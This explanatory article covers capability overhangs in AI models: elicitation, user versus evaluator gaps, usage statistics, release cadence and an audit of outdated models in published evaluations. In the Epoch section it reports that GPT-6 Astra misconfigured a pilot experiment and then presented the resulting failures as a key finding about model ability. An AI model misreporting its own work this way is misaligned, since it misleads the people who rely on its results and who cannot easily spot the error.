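# Capability Overhang in Deployed AI Models

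## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the gap between what a released AI model can do and what people have so far got it to do. In April 2026, for example, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro, a model that OpenAI offers to paying subscribers, a math problem that specialists had failed to solve for sixty years. Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics, and did not know what the problem was, but the model produced a proof from his single prompt.

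The problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard moves, while the model's proof used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics. The raw proof was poorly written, and two experts, Jared Lichtman and Terence Tao, had to shorten it. Tao also thinks the problem may have been easier than people expected. Still, the model could presumably do this from the day OpenAI released it, but no one had previously reported getting it to do so.

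A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. *Capability* means what a model with fixed weights can do when used in some feasible way. *Elicitation* means bringing out an ability, and the easiest way to do it is to write a better prompt. People can also build a *scaffold*, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. They can use more *inference compute*, the computation used to produce an answer, which engineers often count in tokens (the pieces of text the model reads and writes). Or they can do *fine-tuning*, which is further training of the finished model on a small set of examples or tasks. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into this definition of capability, because it changes the weights and may create an ability instead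 of uncovering one.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts such improvements by source. More computation when the model answers gives an "inference gain". Scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning give a "systems gain". An "asset gain" comes from combining the model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised hardware, and the developer's own testers cannot measure it before release.

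Researchers do not agree on what "capability" means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) discusses two ways to make the word precise. Under the first, a model has a capability over a set of inputs if its outputs on them closely match a perfect performer's. Under the second, a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. The definition above falls somewhere between these. It requires a feasible way to make the ability show in the model's output, but the ability does not have to show every time.

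### Why tests and use give only a lower bound

Write c(m, e) for the score of model m on some task under method e, where a method covers the prompt, the scaffold, the compute budget and anything else the user controls. Let T be the set of methods that people have tried and F the set of all feasible methods. Then:

observed(m) = the maximum of c(m, e) over e in T

capability(m) = the maximum of c(m, e) over e in F

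overhang(m) = capability(m) − observed(m)

Every method in T is also in F, so the observed score can never exceed the capability, and the overhang is zero or more. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 40 of 100 programming problems from a plain prompt, 55 when it can run its own code, and 70 with a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Its observed score would be 55 and its capability 70, leaving an overhang of 15 problems that no one knows about.

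While the model and the set F stay the same, trying more methods can only shrink the overhang. But the overhang can grow without any change to the model, because a new tool or cheaper computation adds methods to F and may raise the maximum. For a new model, T starts out almost empty, although many prompts and scaffolds carry over from the previous model.

The size of an overhang depends on what counts as feasible. A government with a data centre can get a model to do things that a student with a subscription cannot, so the same model has a different overhang for each. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling on a model's capabilities "an increasingly elusive target", and report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. People who disagree about the size of the overhang sometimes do so because they assume different resources or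 time. For example, the overhang is larger if answers that cost more than a human expert would charge count as feasible.

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, because "can" means only that some feasible method works. A success is genuine if the model did not copy the answer from its training data, reach it by luck or get it from the person writing the prompt. The last condition can be hard to judge. If an expert writes a page of detailed instructions for one task, part of the ability shown is the expert's. Price's single prompt mostly avoids this problem.

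One success does not prove much either. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between claims that a capability is absent, partly present, and robustly present. A single proof refutes the claim of absence for one kind of problem, but it does not establish how often the model would succeed on other conjectures.

To show that a model cannot do something, a tester would have to rule out every method in F, and each failure rules out at most one, and often none. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred will fail all of a hundred independent attempts about 37% of the time. Someone who can run a thousand attempts and check the answers automatically will almost certainly get a solution.

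If skilled people with large budgets try many different methods and the scores level off, the ceiling is probably near. How far one can extrapolate depends on the method. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for inference compute, where scaling laws are emerging, and harder for scaffolds. They say even the present gap is difficult to estimate for restricted assets.

### The user gap and the evaluator gap

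"What people have so far got it to do" covers very different people. In the invented example, suppose that the 55 came from professional testers, while a typical user gets 30 because he has never turned on the tool that runs code. Measured from the typical user, the distance to the model's capability is 40 problems, and it splits into two parts:

capability − typical user's score = (testers' score − typical user's score) + (capability − testers' score)

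The 25 problems in the first bracket make up the *user gap*, the part of the overhang that exists because users haven't tried, or don't know about, abilities that others have already shown the model has. The 15 in the second make up the *evaluator gap*, the part that exists because tests fail to bring out abilities the model has.

The user gap and the evaluator gap can change independently. Experts may know an ability thoroughly, with published scores and tutorials, while most of the public has never tried it. The user gap is then large, and the evaluator gap may be close to zero. An ability can also move from one gap to the other. If it depends on a good scaffold that nobody has found yet, it is part of the evaluator gap, and when someone publishes the method, it becomes part of the user gap for everyone who hasn't read it. Goemans and colleagues point out that such methods spread freely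 even when the model does not.

Only the evaluator gap directly threatens a safety assessment. Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60 or more on some dangerous task needs extra safeguards. The testers get 55, so the developer releases the model without them, but the model can actually score 70. The mistake is the same whether the typical user gets 30 or 50. Goemans and colleagues call this mistake "elicitation failure" and distinguish it from failing to control dangerous abilities that the developer did find.

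The same mistake can enter a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If the case rests on the claim that the model lacks some ability, an evaluator gap can make that claim false. The user gap matters less directly, through what might be called the *observed-use argument*, the part of a safety case that infers a model's future safety from its record in deployment. Millions of conversations without incident are weaker evidence if people used the model only for simple things in nearly all of them.

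### History of the term

In discussions of AI, "overhang" first referred to computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a case where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The first such system would then arrive with many copies. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, emphasizes algorithms that suddenly use existing hardware far better. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

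In July 2020, soon after the release of the language model GPT-3, Andy Jones gave the word "overhang" a wider meaning. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he used it for a situation in which people had long been able to build transformative AI without anyone realising it. He feared that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. The word did not yet refer to overlooked abilities in a finished model, only to overlooked ability to build one. Usage was still loose in 2023, when *Taboo “compute overhang”* advised people to avoid the hardware versions of the term or define them each time.

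Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was using "capabilities overhang" for finished models by November 2022. In *Import AI 310* (2022), an issue of his newsletter, he discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which are nearly absent in small models and appear rather suddenly in larger ones. He reasoned that researchers knew of these abilities only because someone had built a test for each, so there were probably others that nobody had thought to test for, and today's models were "far more capable than we think". This inference is reasonable, but the list can't be used to estimate how many abilities remain undiscovered, because it includes only those that tests found. In March 2023, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Clark applied the point to GPT-4. He wrote that when it came out, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what it could do, so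 they did not know the full range of possible misuse either. The term still appears in the title of *Import AI 438* (2025), as "cyber capability overhang".

By 2026 companies were using the term in a different sense. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. OpenAI measures it mainly by comparing typical subscribers with the heaviest users, and concedes that this doesn't capture the most the tools can do. The document also presents OpenAI's programme for governments that want wider adoption, so the company has a commercial interest in this framing. In June 2026 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said much the same in less promotional terms. In remarks to developers included in Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he said that models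 can do more than people use them for and that nobody should assume deployment will keep up.

So Clark was mostly talking about the evaluator gap and OpenAI about the user gap, and it would be a mistake to treat OpenAI's evidence as support for Clark's worry, or the reverse. From here on, "capability overhang" covers both gaps, which are named separately where the difference matters, and does not refer to spare hardware. A capability overhang also differs from the older sense, a hardware overhang, in that it can recur with every release. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objected that hardware overhangs are one-off events.

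### The hypothesis that fast replacement makes it worse

The worry about pace is that companies replace models before anyone has learned what they can do. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, argues roughly that untapped abilities pile up because companies have to divide their effort between studying the models they have and building the next ones, and competition pushes them towards building. Its example is GPT-3, most of whose known abilities were discovered after its release, as people played with the model, improved prompts and built scaffolds. The post also argues that this weakens safety policies that tell a developer to stop when a test score crosses some line. These policies assume that the test shows roughly what the model can do, but the model's real ability may be well past the line by the time its score reaches it.

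Several replies to the post dispute that the gap is growing. One commenter guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to draw out much of the capability that is easy to reach. The commenter says performance may lag on messy real-world tasks, but that the lag can be roughly bounded by assuming a model could do as well on them as on the tasks it was trained for. The same commenter guesses that very heavy spending on inference compute might match the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, at a much higher cost. Another commenter points to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which worked for a long time to improve its own scaffolds but gained little compared with waiting six months for better-trained models.

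The post's author concedes that the overhang has grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and says the main point is that people consistently underestimate it. A commenter expects it to grow because present elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually and before anyone notices. This is speculative, as the commenter acknowledges, but a bound based on familiar tasks would not rule it out.

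The two sides of this dispute are partly arguing about different claims. An overhang can be real but stable, and it can also grow for reasons unrelated to the replacement of models, such as cheaper computation. The hypothesis holds only if people are still finding important abilities in a model when its successor arrives, and if what they learned about the old model doesn't carry over well enough to close the gap in the new one. A useful check, suggested by one sceptic, is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago, with the best elicitation available now, could match today's models.

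Usage records and surveys can show the size of the user gap, but they provide little information about the ceiling. Audits of published evaluations show how hard testers tried before a release and how much time they had. In some experiments, researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model, so they know what is there and can measure how much of it elicitation recovers. Other experiments keep the weights fixed and vary the tools or compute, which directly measures how much a score depends on the method. Abilities found after release show what earlier tests missed, but they are a biased sample because people don't publish lists of abilities they looked for and did not find.

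## What usage records and surveys show

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on the gap between ordinary and heavy use of a model. In a January 2026 study, it counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT produced for each subscriber. A model produces these tokens as it works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI treats their number as a sign of how demanding the request was. The study included only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone compared had the same access to reasoning models and tools.

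The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. The ratio per message was almost three, which implies that the heavier user sent very roughly twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and more than five times as many per message. A few very heavy users could have raised the employee average considerably. However, OpenAI excluded its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent, and including it would have made the ratio larger.

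Neither ratio has a fixed relation to what the model can do. If every subscriber used ten times as many reasoning tokens, the heavy user would still use seven times the median.

OpenAI also reports that 19% of monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These shares are easier to interpret than the token counts, because someone who has never tried a feature can't have learned from experience that it doesn't help. Most of these users had tried each feature, though perhaps only once.

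The comparison between countries depends heavily on who is in the sample. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI points out that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually keen users. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, from the German technology site heise online, adds that people in each country also use other companies' models, and OpenAI cannot see that use.

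### The gap between firms

In 2026 OpenAI made similar comparisons between its business customers. In May, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* found that "frontier firms" used 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms, measured in tokens generated. Message volume explained 36% of the gap, and OpenAI attributed the rest to richer and more complex use. The difference was largest for Codex, where workers at frontier firms sent 16 times as many messages. In August, *Enterprise signals* gave a ratio of 8.3.

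Read together, the two reports seem to show the gap more than doubling within weeks, but OpenAI had changed its definitions:

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier firm | At the 95th percentile of usage | In the top 10% that month by output tokens per active user |
| Typical firm | No definition given | Between the 45th and 55th percentiles |
| Measure | Tokens per worker | Output tokens per active user |
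| Earlier ratio | 2 (April 2025) | 2.6 (January 2026) |
| Latest ratio | 3.5 | 8.3 (June 2026) |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. The 2.6 and 8.3 figures use the same definition, so they show that use became more unequal. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which announced the August figures, reports that the gap appears across industries and company sizes. However, OpenAI re-ranks the firms each month by the same quantity it then compares. The top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January, and a firm could enter it by running one very large project. The rise therefore doesn't show that the same firms kept pulling ahead.

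Much of the increase probably came from agents. By June, Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent that reads files, runs programs and corrects its own errors writes far more than a chatbot answering a question, so adopting one can multiply a firm's token count even if the value of the work grows much less. Token use at typical firms also grew over the year, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 depending on the industry.

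The gap between firms widened while companies were releasing models quickly, which is consistent with the claim that fast replacement of models widens the overhang. But the most likely reason is that some firms adopted agents, a new kind of scaffold, sooner than others. The reports cover no period in which agents spread while models stayed the same, so the two effects can't be separated.

Usage records and surveys contain some evidence of a user gap. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its agents run on the same underlying models, so a firm that uses only the chat window leaves some of the abilities available to it unused. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms use plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, the shares are 19% and 3%. Among OpenAI's employees, 95% use plugins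 weekly, though people who build a product are a poor standard for everyone else.

### What happened when the software chose

None of these comparisons separates people who don't know about an ability from people who don't need it. A change OpenAI made in August 2025 comes closer, because it altered the product for a very large number of people at once while their needs stayed much the same. Before then, users had to switch by hand between fast answers, reasoning models and coding (9to5Mac, 2025). GPT-5, released on 7 August, included a component that chose for them.

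Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in posts that LatestLY reproduced that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, the share had risen from 7% to 24%.

Fast Company (2025) took the earlier figures as a sign that many people weren't using AI to the full. Willison (2025) concluded only that few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, the default model. Willison's reading is safer because the figures are daily shares. A subscriber who used a reasoning model once a week would not be counted on most days.

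The rise among free users is hard to interpret because many of them may have had no way to choose a reasoning model before the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave them their first access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Plus subscribers already had access, so their rise is better evidence, but it could still have other causes. Altman gave no figures for a comparison group that kept the old menu, OpenAI withdrew several older models at the launch, and people try things out when a product is new. In the same series of posts, Altman also announced higher limits on reasoning for Plus subscribers. That increase came too late to explain the rise he had already measured, but it would make any later figures harder to interpret.

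Even so, subscribers' jobs and homework cannot have changed much in three days. Many subscribers were evidently already asking questions that OpenAI's software would select for reasoning, but had been getting quick answers. OpenAI narrowed this part of the user gap by changing a default, without having to teach users anything. The benefit to users is less clear, because Altman's figures measure use and not the quality of the answers. Use also remained unequal, as OpenAI was still reporting the sevenfold difference between Plus subscribers five months later.

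A fault at launch may also have led people who tried GPT-5 once that day and gave up to underestimate it. The component that chose between modes was not working for much of the first day, and Altman acknowledged that the model may have seemed less intelligent as a result.

### How users judge and learn

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a language model's answer to one question affects people's expectations of how it will do on others. Survey respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave their estimate again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests and ranged from arithmetic to law. The researchers gathered 18,972 examples of people changing or keeping their estimates.

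For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to prompt a revision, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. Across 10,000 random pairs, the model's average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

This asymmetry could contribute to a user gap, since one early failure may put a person off a whole family of tasks. But the asymmetry may be reasonable. Naming a basic colour correctly is hardly evidence that a model can do chemistry, whereas getting the colour wrong would be a reason for doubt.

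Vafa and colleagues also compared people's expectations with what eight models could actually do. For a given question, let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will. The score for one question is:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Confidence earns credit when the model is right, as does doubt, weighted by α, when the model is wrong. Someone for whom errors have serious consequences has a large α, and will rely on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

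Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from zero to one and found that expectations fitted GPT-4 best at the 50% threshold (0.569). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, because people see a few good answers and expect too many more. The ranking at the 99% threshold isn't very reliable, since the scores differ by about 0.01 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with a trained predictor standing in for real people. The models are also long out of date, and people have had more than two years to get used to better ones.

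If the finding holds, it complicates the idea that people simply underestimate AI. Overconfident users try tasks that the model cannot do, so even a strong model can give poor results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do all arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly decides that the first is good only for arithmetic, but uses the second for every kind of mathematics. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet it makes more errors in use. A model's success rate among its users can therefore be a poor guide to its capability, even apart from any hidden abilities.

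Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users of Claude, its chatbot, attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land, the data came from a million conversations held between 5 and 12 February 2026, and Anthropic counted people as experienced if they had used Claude for at least six months. The Decoder reports that their success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than that of newer users. The difference fell to about 3 points after Anthropic controlled for the task, and was about 4 with its full set of controls, which included the choice of model and the user's country.

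The difference is small, and learning may not explain all of it. People who got poor results may have given up before six months, leaving the more successful ones in the experienced group even if nobody improved. Claude judged from the transcripts whether each conversation reached its goal, so experienced users' clearer requests might also have made success easier to recognise.

To the extent that practice explains the difference, it counts somewhat against the replacement hypothesis. Anthropic had released several new models during the previous six months, so the experienced users must have learned part of what they knew on older models, and that knowledge seems to have carried over to the newer ones.

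Knowing the field a task belonged to made more difference to success than being a programmer by trade in a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, published in June 2026. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions and counted success only where there was verifiable evidence, such as code passing tests. Experts in the task's field succeeded in 33% of sessions and novices in 15%, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. In sessions that involved code, software engineers succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

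The gap between intermediate users and experts was modest, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing a subject reasonably well. But the 18-point gap between novices and experts can't all count as unused ability in the model, because experts may choose more suitable tasks and supply some of the knowledge the model lacks. They can also tell when the result is wrong.

### Good reasons for light use

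Reasoning tokens measure effort, which is different from ability. OpenAI concedes that a short response can be very valuable and a long one may add little. A vague request can use more tokens than a precise one because the model has to explore several readings of it. In that case, a token count would rate the person who wrote the vague request as making deeper use of the model.

Many people also have no hard task to give an AI model. heise online observes that the 19% of Enterprise users who had never tried data analysis may include people with no data to analyse. Someone who wants ChatGPT to translate letters or polish emails may have none either. In the August figures, the gap between frontier and typical firms was 11.7 in information and technology but 5.3 in manufacturing. This may be partly because a software company has more work that an agent can do.

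OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider use, which is a reason for caution about its labels. "Thinking capabilities" and "intelligence" both refer to counts of tokens, though they sound like things everyone should want more of. The company's January study also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This correlation doesn't show that other workers would save as much time if they used the same features, because people whose work suits those features would both use them more and save more time with them.

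Finally, people may use a model lightly because they have tried it on demanding work and found the results unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marked the results against a list of what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

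In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The next month, Hong (2026) reported results for six models, including the successors of both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Hong and colleagues write that the staff would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch saves 65% of the work. Some of the errors were also hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to check the experiment's settings to notice the mistake.

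A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to delegate. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, and that it takes d hours to brief the model and check its work. The model succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the person does the whole task himself. The expected time with the model is d + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only if:

p > d/H

To save time on a ten-hour task that takes two hours to brief and check, the model has to succeed more than 20% of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of cases on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects. At that rate, a person who handed over such projects without knowing which ones the model does well would lose time. The calculation treats a failed attempt as worthless, so it underestimates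 the benefit when the result needs only small repairs. It also overestimates the benefit when users can't recognise errors, which is more likely if they are novices.

Like any tests, Epoch's used particular instructions and tools, so the scores are lower bounds on what the models could do. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score. Epoch's staff, at least, began to rely on a model for charting once the results were good enough, and they now partly automate it in their daily work.

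A sound decision not to use a model can also go out of date. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional's standard. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, though the later test also used stronger scaffolding, so the new model does not account for all of the improvement. Someone who gave up on the earlier agents and hasn't tried again may now be missing something useful. Fast replacement of models could therefore widen the user gap just because people are slow to try again. The usage reports do not record why people stopped, so they can't show how common this is.

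### Abilities that leave no trace

Calculating the user gap requires the testers' score and the typical user's score on the same tasks, and OpenAI's reports contain neither. The rise in the use of reasoning among Plus subscribers is good evidence that the gap exists, and differences in plugin and skill use probably reflect it too. But a ratio of 7, 8.3 or 15 can't be converted into a number of tasks that people could have done and didn't. To measure the gap directly, researchers could have skilled users redo a sample of ordinary users' real requests with the same model, then ask judges to compare the results without knowing who produced which.

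Even a perfect measurement of this kind would miss abilities that nobody has found, because the methods of the heaviest user, or of an OpenAI employee, belong to T, the set of methods that people have tried. In the invented example of 100 programming problems, the model was capable of solving 70. If it were capable of solving 95, but nobody had found the methods for solving the additional 25, the usage records would be the same.

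Heavy use offers some reassurance, because the more things people try, the more likely someone is to find a hidden ability. But this depends on how varied the attempts are, which a token count doesn't measure. A firm that runs the same Codex job ten thousand times generates many tokens and adds almost nothing to T. OpenAI's automated systems sort messages by subject, but under headings such as writing and coding, where an unexpected ability would not stand out. Before Liam Price typed his prompt, such records could have shown how often people asked GPT-5.4 Pro about mathematics and how long it worked on their questions, but not that it could solve Erdős's problem.

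## Published evaluations and the pace of releases

Researchers who publish evaluations generally test models on harder and more varied tasks than most users try, so they could find abilities that never show up in usage records. How many they find depends partly on how long they can study each model before moving on to a newer one.

The table lists the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from May 2025 to November 2026, leaving out smaller and cheaper ones. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and from endoflife.date, a public list of release and retirement dates for software products and AI models.

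| Anthropic | Released | Days since previous | OpenAI | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | | o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 2–3 months | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
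| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |

From August 2025 on, each company released a main model every 58 days on average. Together they released one about every four weeks, including two on 5 February 2026. Counting smaller models, Anthropic alone released 16 over those 15 months.

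The intervals between releases did not shorten steadily during this period. OpenAI's first four intervals after GPT-5 averaged 53 days and its last four averaged 64, while Anthropic's average fell from 64 to 52. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's main models came roughly 175 days apart, so the larger change came earlier. These averages depend on which models count as main ones. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, which is mainly for programming, OpenAI's recent average would be 67 days.

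Some people also had less time with these models than the release dates suggest. Only a limited group of customers got GPT-5.6 at first, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. GPT-6 Astra was off by default for large organisations at launch, 9to5Mac later reported. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it and restored it on 1 July, so users lost 19 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 arrived.

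An outside team that tests every main model from one company has about eight weeks for each, or about four weeks if it covers both companies. That includes the time to write up the results, unless the team lets its studies overlap.

Testers may also get a version of the model that the developer later improves. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic never released to the public. The institute's initial evaluation covered the older version, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

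### What happens to old models

A model usually remains available for some time after its successor appears, but ordinary users lose access before programmers do. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after releasing it, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, after four months. Programmers could still use both through the API, which lets other software call a model. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from its chat app after about five months and from its API after exactly a year.

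Researchers can keep studying a model after its successor is released. GPT-5.4 Pro, from which Liam Price got his proof, was still available through the API in late November 2026, after OpenAI had released four newer main models.

Once a developer withdraws a model completely, outsiders can no longer try new methods on it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. The company gives at least 60 days' notice, preserves the weights, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retires models because keeping them available is costly and complex.

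Thousands of published evaluations used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI shut down in its API on 23 October 2026. Nobody outside the company can now rerun those tests with a better prompt or scaffold. But anyone with a copy of a model with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, can keep running it.

Withdrawing models also makes the replacement hypothesis harder to test. One proposed test was whether old models, with the best elicitation now available, could match current ones. McFadyen and colleagues did some of the preparatory work by running three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same simple scaffold. Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026 and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for 11 December, so outsiders will not be able to repeat the comparison with 2027 scaffolds.

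A model's settings can change while it is available. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in ChatGPT under the "Extended" setting, and did not restore the old level until 4 February. The model therefore reasoned less in tests run during those weeks than in tests run under the same setting in December, and a reader would need to know the test dates to notice.

### The *Frontier Lag* audit

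Most researchers don't give that date, according to *Frontier Lag*, in which Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in published evaluations with the best ones available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that reported a numerical result for at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to sort the papers and extract the details, mostly from abstracts, and coded a sample by hand as a check.

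Their yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers had no gap because the researchers had tested the best model then available. The gap grew by 4.07 points per year of publication.

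Both figures depend on assumptions about dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, and for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52. This figure requires the least guesswork, but researchers who report their dates may also take more care to test recent models.

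The growth is positive under every delay tested, although it falls to 1.83 points a year if the delay is one year. It was also very uneven. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for papers published from 2025 on. Nearly every 2023 paper had a gap of either zero or 12.63 points, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. In nearly 1,900 papers, the best model was identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead counted every such mention as the best OpenAI model in ChatGPT at the time, the median fell to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous, because they checked 75 of these papers where the test came after GPT-4o's release and the full text named an OpenAI model, and 46 had used a model older than GPT-4o. Choosing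 the model by date, a less extreme assumption, gave a median of 9.01 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts:

- **Temporal lag** is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best model available when the test took place.
- **Tier lag** means that researchers tested a weaker model although a better one from the same family was out, with the two released within 90 days of each other. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are an example.
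- **Configuration underspecification** means that a paper does not report settings such as reasoning, tools, scaffolds and prompts.

In the 4,014 papers with tier lag, the better sibling was a median of 12.63 points ahead. This gap isn't evidence that tier lag exists, because Gringras and Salahshoor included only papers where a better sibling was available. Almost two thirds of the comparisons also involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

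Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every model setting that applied. Among full texts on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Among full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to tools.

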